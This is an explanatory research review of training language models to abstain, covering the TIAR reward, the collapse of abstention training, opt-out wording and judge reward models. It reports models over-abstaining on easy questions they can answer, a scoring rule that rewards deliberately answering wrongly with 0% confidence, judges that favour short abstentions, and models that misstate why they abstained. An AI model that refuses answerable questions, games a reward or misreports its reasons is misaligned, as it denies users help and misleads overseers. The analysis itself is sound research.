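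The simplest reward for teaching a model to abstain is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. By Chow's rule, the model should answer if its chance of being right is above one half. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. The model tries each question eight times. If a share *p* of the attempts that gave an answer were right, the ideal reward for abstaining is 1 − 2*p*, which is +1 when every answer was wrong and −1 when every answer was right.

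This doesn't move the threshold, because an answer earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which is less than 1 − 2*p* exactly when *p* is below one half. It only strengthens the lesson on questions that are clearly easy or clearly hard.

Putting the new reward directly into group-relative training raised the group's average on hard questions, which weakened the signal for the few right answers. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the usual advantages first and then add 1 − 2*p* to those of the abstentions. If one attempt is right, five are wrong and two abstain, the usual advantages are +2.1, −0.7 and +0.7 respectively. The correction raises the abstentions' advantage to about +1.4, which is still below that of the right answer.

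If six of eight attempts are wrong and two abstain, abstaining gets the highest reward and no wrong answer gets a positive advantage. This is better than rewarding the least bad of eight wrong answers. But if all eight attempts are wrong, they all receive a reward of −1 and the model learns nothing, so the method works only if the model already abstains occasionally.

TIAR's measured benefit is small. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did better than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets. According to the abstract, TIAR gets the best results in five of six categories, but in the main table it has the sole best score with this model in only one category and ties for best in another. The figures come from a single training run, and the verdicts of the model used to judge the answers match human judgments about 82% of the time.

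Abstention training can also teach a model to abstain from questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with penalties high enough that answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering an easy question fell from 100% to less than 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer the easy questions, it still got 94% to 97% of them right.

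The model loses points on hard questions and becomes less likely to answer any question, including easy ones. Once it almost always abstains, it produces hardly any answers to learn from. Training normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but this penalty fades at the same rate as the reward signal and can't reverse the change. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented this collapse. A developer might not notice the problem, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

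Group-relative training also distorts the threshold. Suppose seven attempts out of eight abstain and one is wrong. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a right answer in its place would get +2.6. The model then learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above one half, even if the developer set a penalty that implies a threshold of 90%. Che and colleagues think TIAR avoided these problems because its penalty of 1 implies a threshold of one half anyway, and because its training questions were probably not hard enough on average to cause a collapse.

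Their remedy is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, and to apply the threshold only when the model is in use. Rewarding accurate confidence alone would create a different incentive to avoid hard tasks. If a model has a 40% chance of being right and honestly reports 40%, it scores 0.76 on average under a common scoring rule, which gives 1 minus the squared error. If it deliberately answered wrongly and reported 0%, it would score 1. Adding a large enough reward for right answers removes this incentive. With both rewards, the small model answered more questions and was right more often.

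Moon instead tried training a model, OLMo 3 7B, to obey thresholds, using 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions at stricter thresholds, but the same added sentence still made it answer nearly every question.

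Developers can also train the judge to value abstention in the responses it judges. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* did this with pairs of legal responses, in some of which the preferred response abstained. At first the training barely helped. Training Ministral-8B on the legal pairs alone raised the share of pairs in which it picked the preferred response from 59.3% to 61.9%.

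Part of the problem was that the training method adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response, which tends to favour short responses, and abstentions are usually short. A judge could therefore score abstentions highly only because of their length. After the researchers rewrote responses to make their lengths more similar, accuracy rose to 81.8%, and to 84.9% with general training pairs added. These figures also include pairs that tested whether an answer was correct or complete, so they don't show how much the judge improved on abstentions. The experiments also didn't test whether a model trained with this judge would abstain at the right times.

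### "None is right", "I cannot tell" and a request for new candidates

Judges may decline to choose because they are unsure which candidate is right or because they know that none is. Developers need to know which reason applies, because the two call for different remedies. They can record every candidate as bad only if none is right.

The wording of an opt-out affects how often models choose it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer to medical questions with one of three opt-outs. On difficult cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose the opt-out just over 50% of the time when it was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Most of the 17 models showed the same order. Otherwise, the models picked a wrong answer.

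Guo and colleagues suggest that models avoid options that give them less authority. A simpler explanation is that "I don't know" poorly describes a judge that has ruled out every answer. Kim and Jung's instruction to abstain if unsure has a similar problem. Under either explanation, a judge that can only reject a list by choosing "I don't know" will probably reject fewer of the lists that lack a correct answer.

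Offering both "None of the Above" and "I don't know" doesn't guarantee that models will use them properly. The team told models to choose the first if they could rule out every answer and the second if they weren't certain enough. On average, they chose "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. The effect of adding the second option is hard to predict. It made some models more cautious and others less, and when GPT-5.2 answered without written reasoning, its wrong answers rose by 3 points on the journal cases and fell by 2 on exam questions.

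Models are also poor at explaining why they abstained. Ling and colleagues asked models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because they couldn't answer the question or because nobody could. The models gave the second reason at least 94.6% of the time, although every question had a definite answer. A model's claim that no option is right therefore needs checking before anyone uses it as a label.

Judges would give more information by reporting two probabilities than by pressing a single button to reject every option. The first is the probability that the right answer is on the list, and the second is the probability that they would pick it if it were. Suppose one judge reports 70% and 90%, and another reports 90% and 70%. Both have a 63% chance of being right, so with a threshold of 75% both should abstain. A complete list would raise the first judge's chance to 90%, which is enough to choose,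 but the second's only to 70%, so the second judge needs help telling the candidates apart. That help would not be enough for the first judge, because even an expert who always recognised the right answer would lose 0.2 points on average if forced to choose from the same list.

Asking for new candidates can be the wrong decision even when the judge is right that every option is bad, for instance if the question has no answer. The value of asking is the payoff the judge expects from the new list minus the cost of producing it, and this value replaces *a* in Chow's rule. It may well be negative if the new list comes from the same model and the judge is no better at spotting wrong answers. No published test appears to offer a judge this request alongside "none is right" and "I cannot tell" and measure whether the judge picks the one that leads to a right answer.
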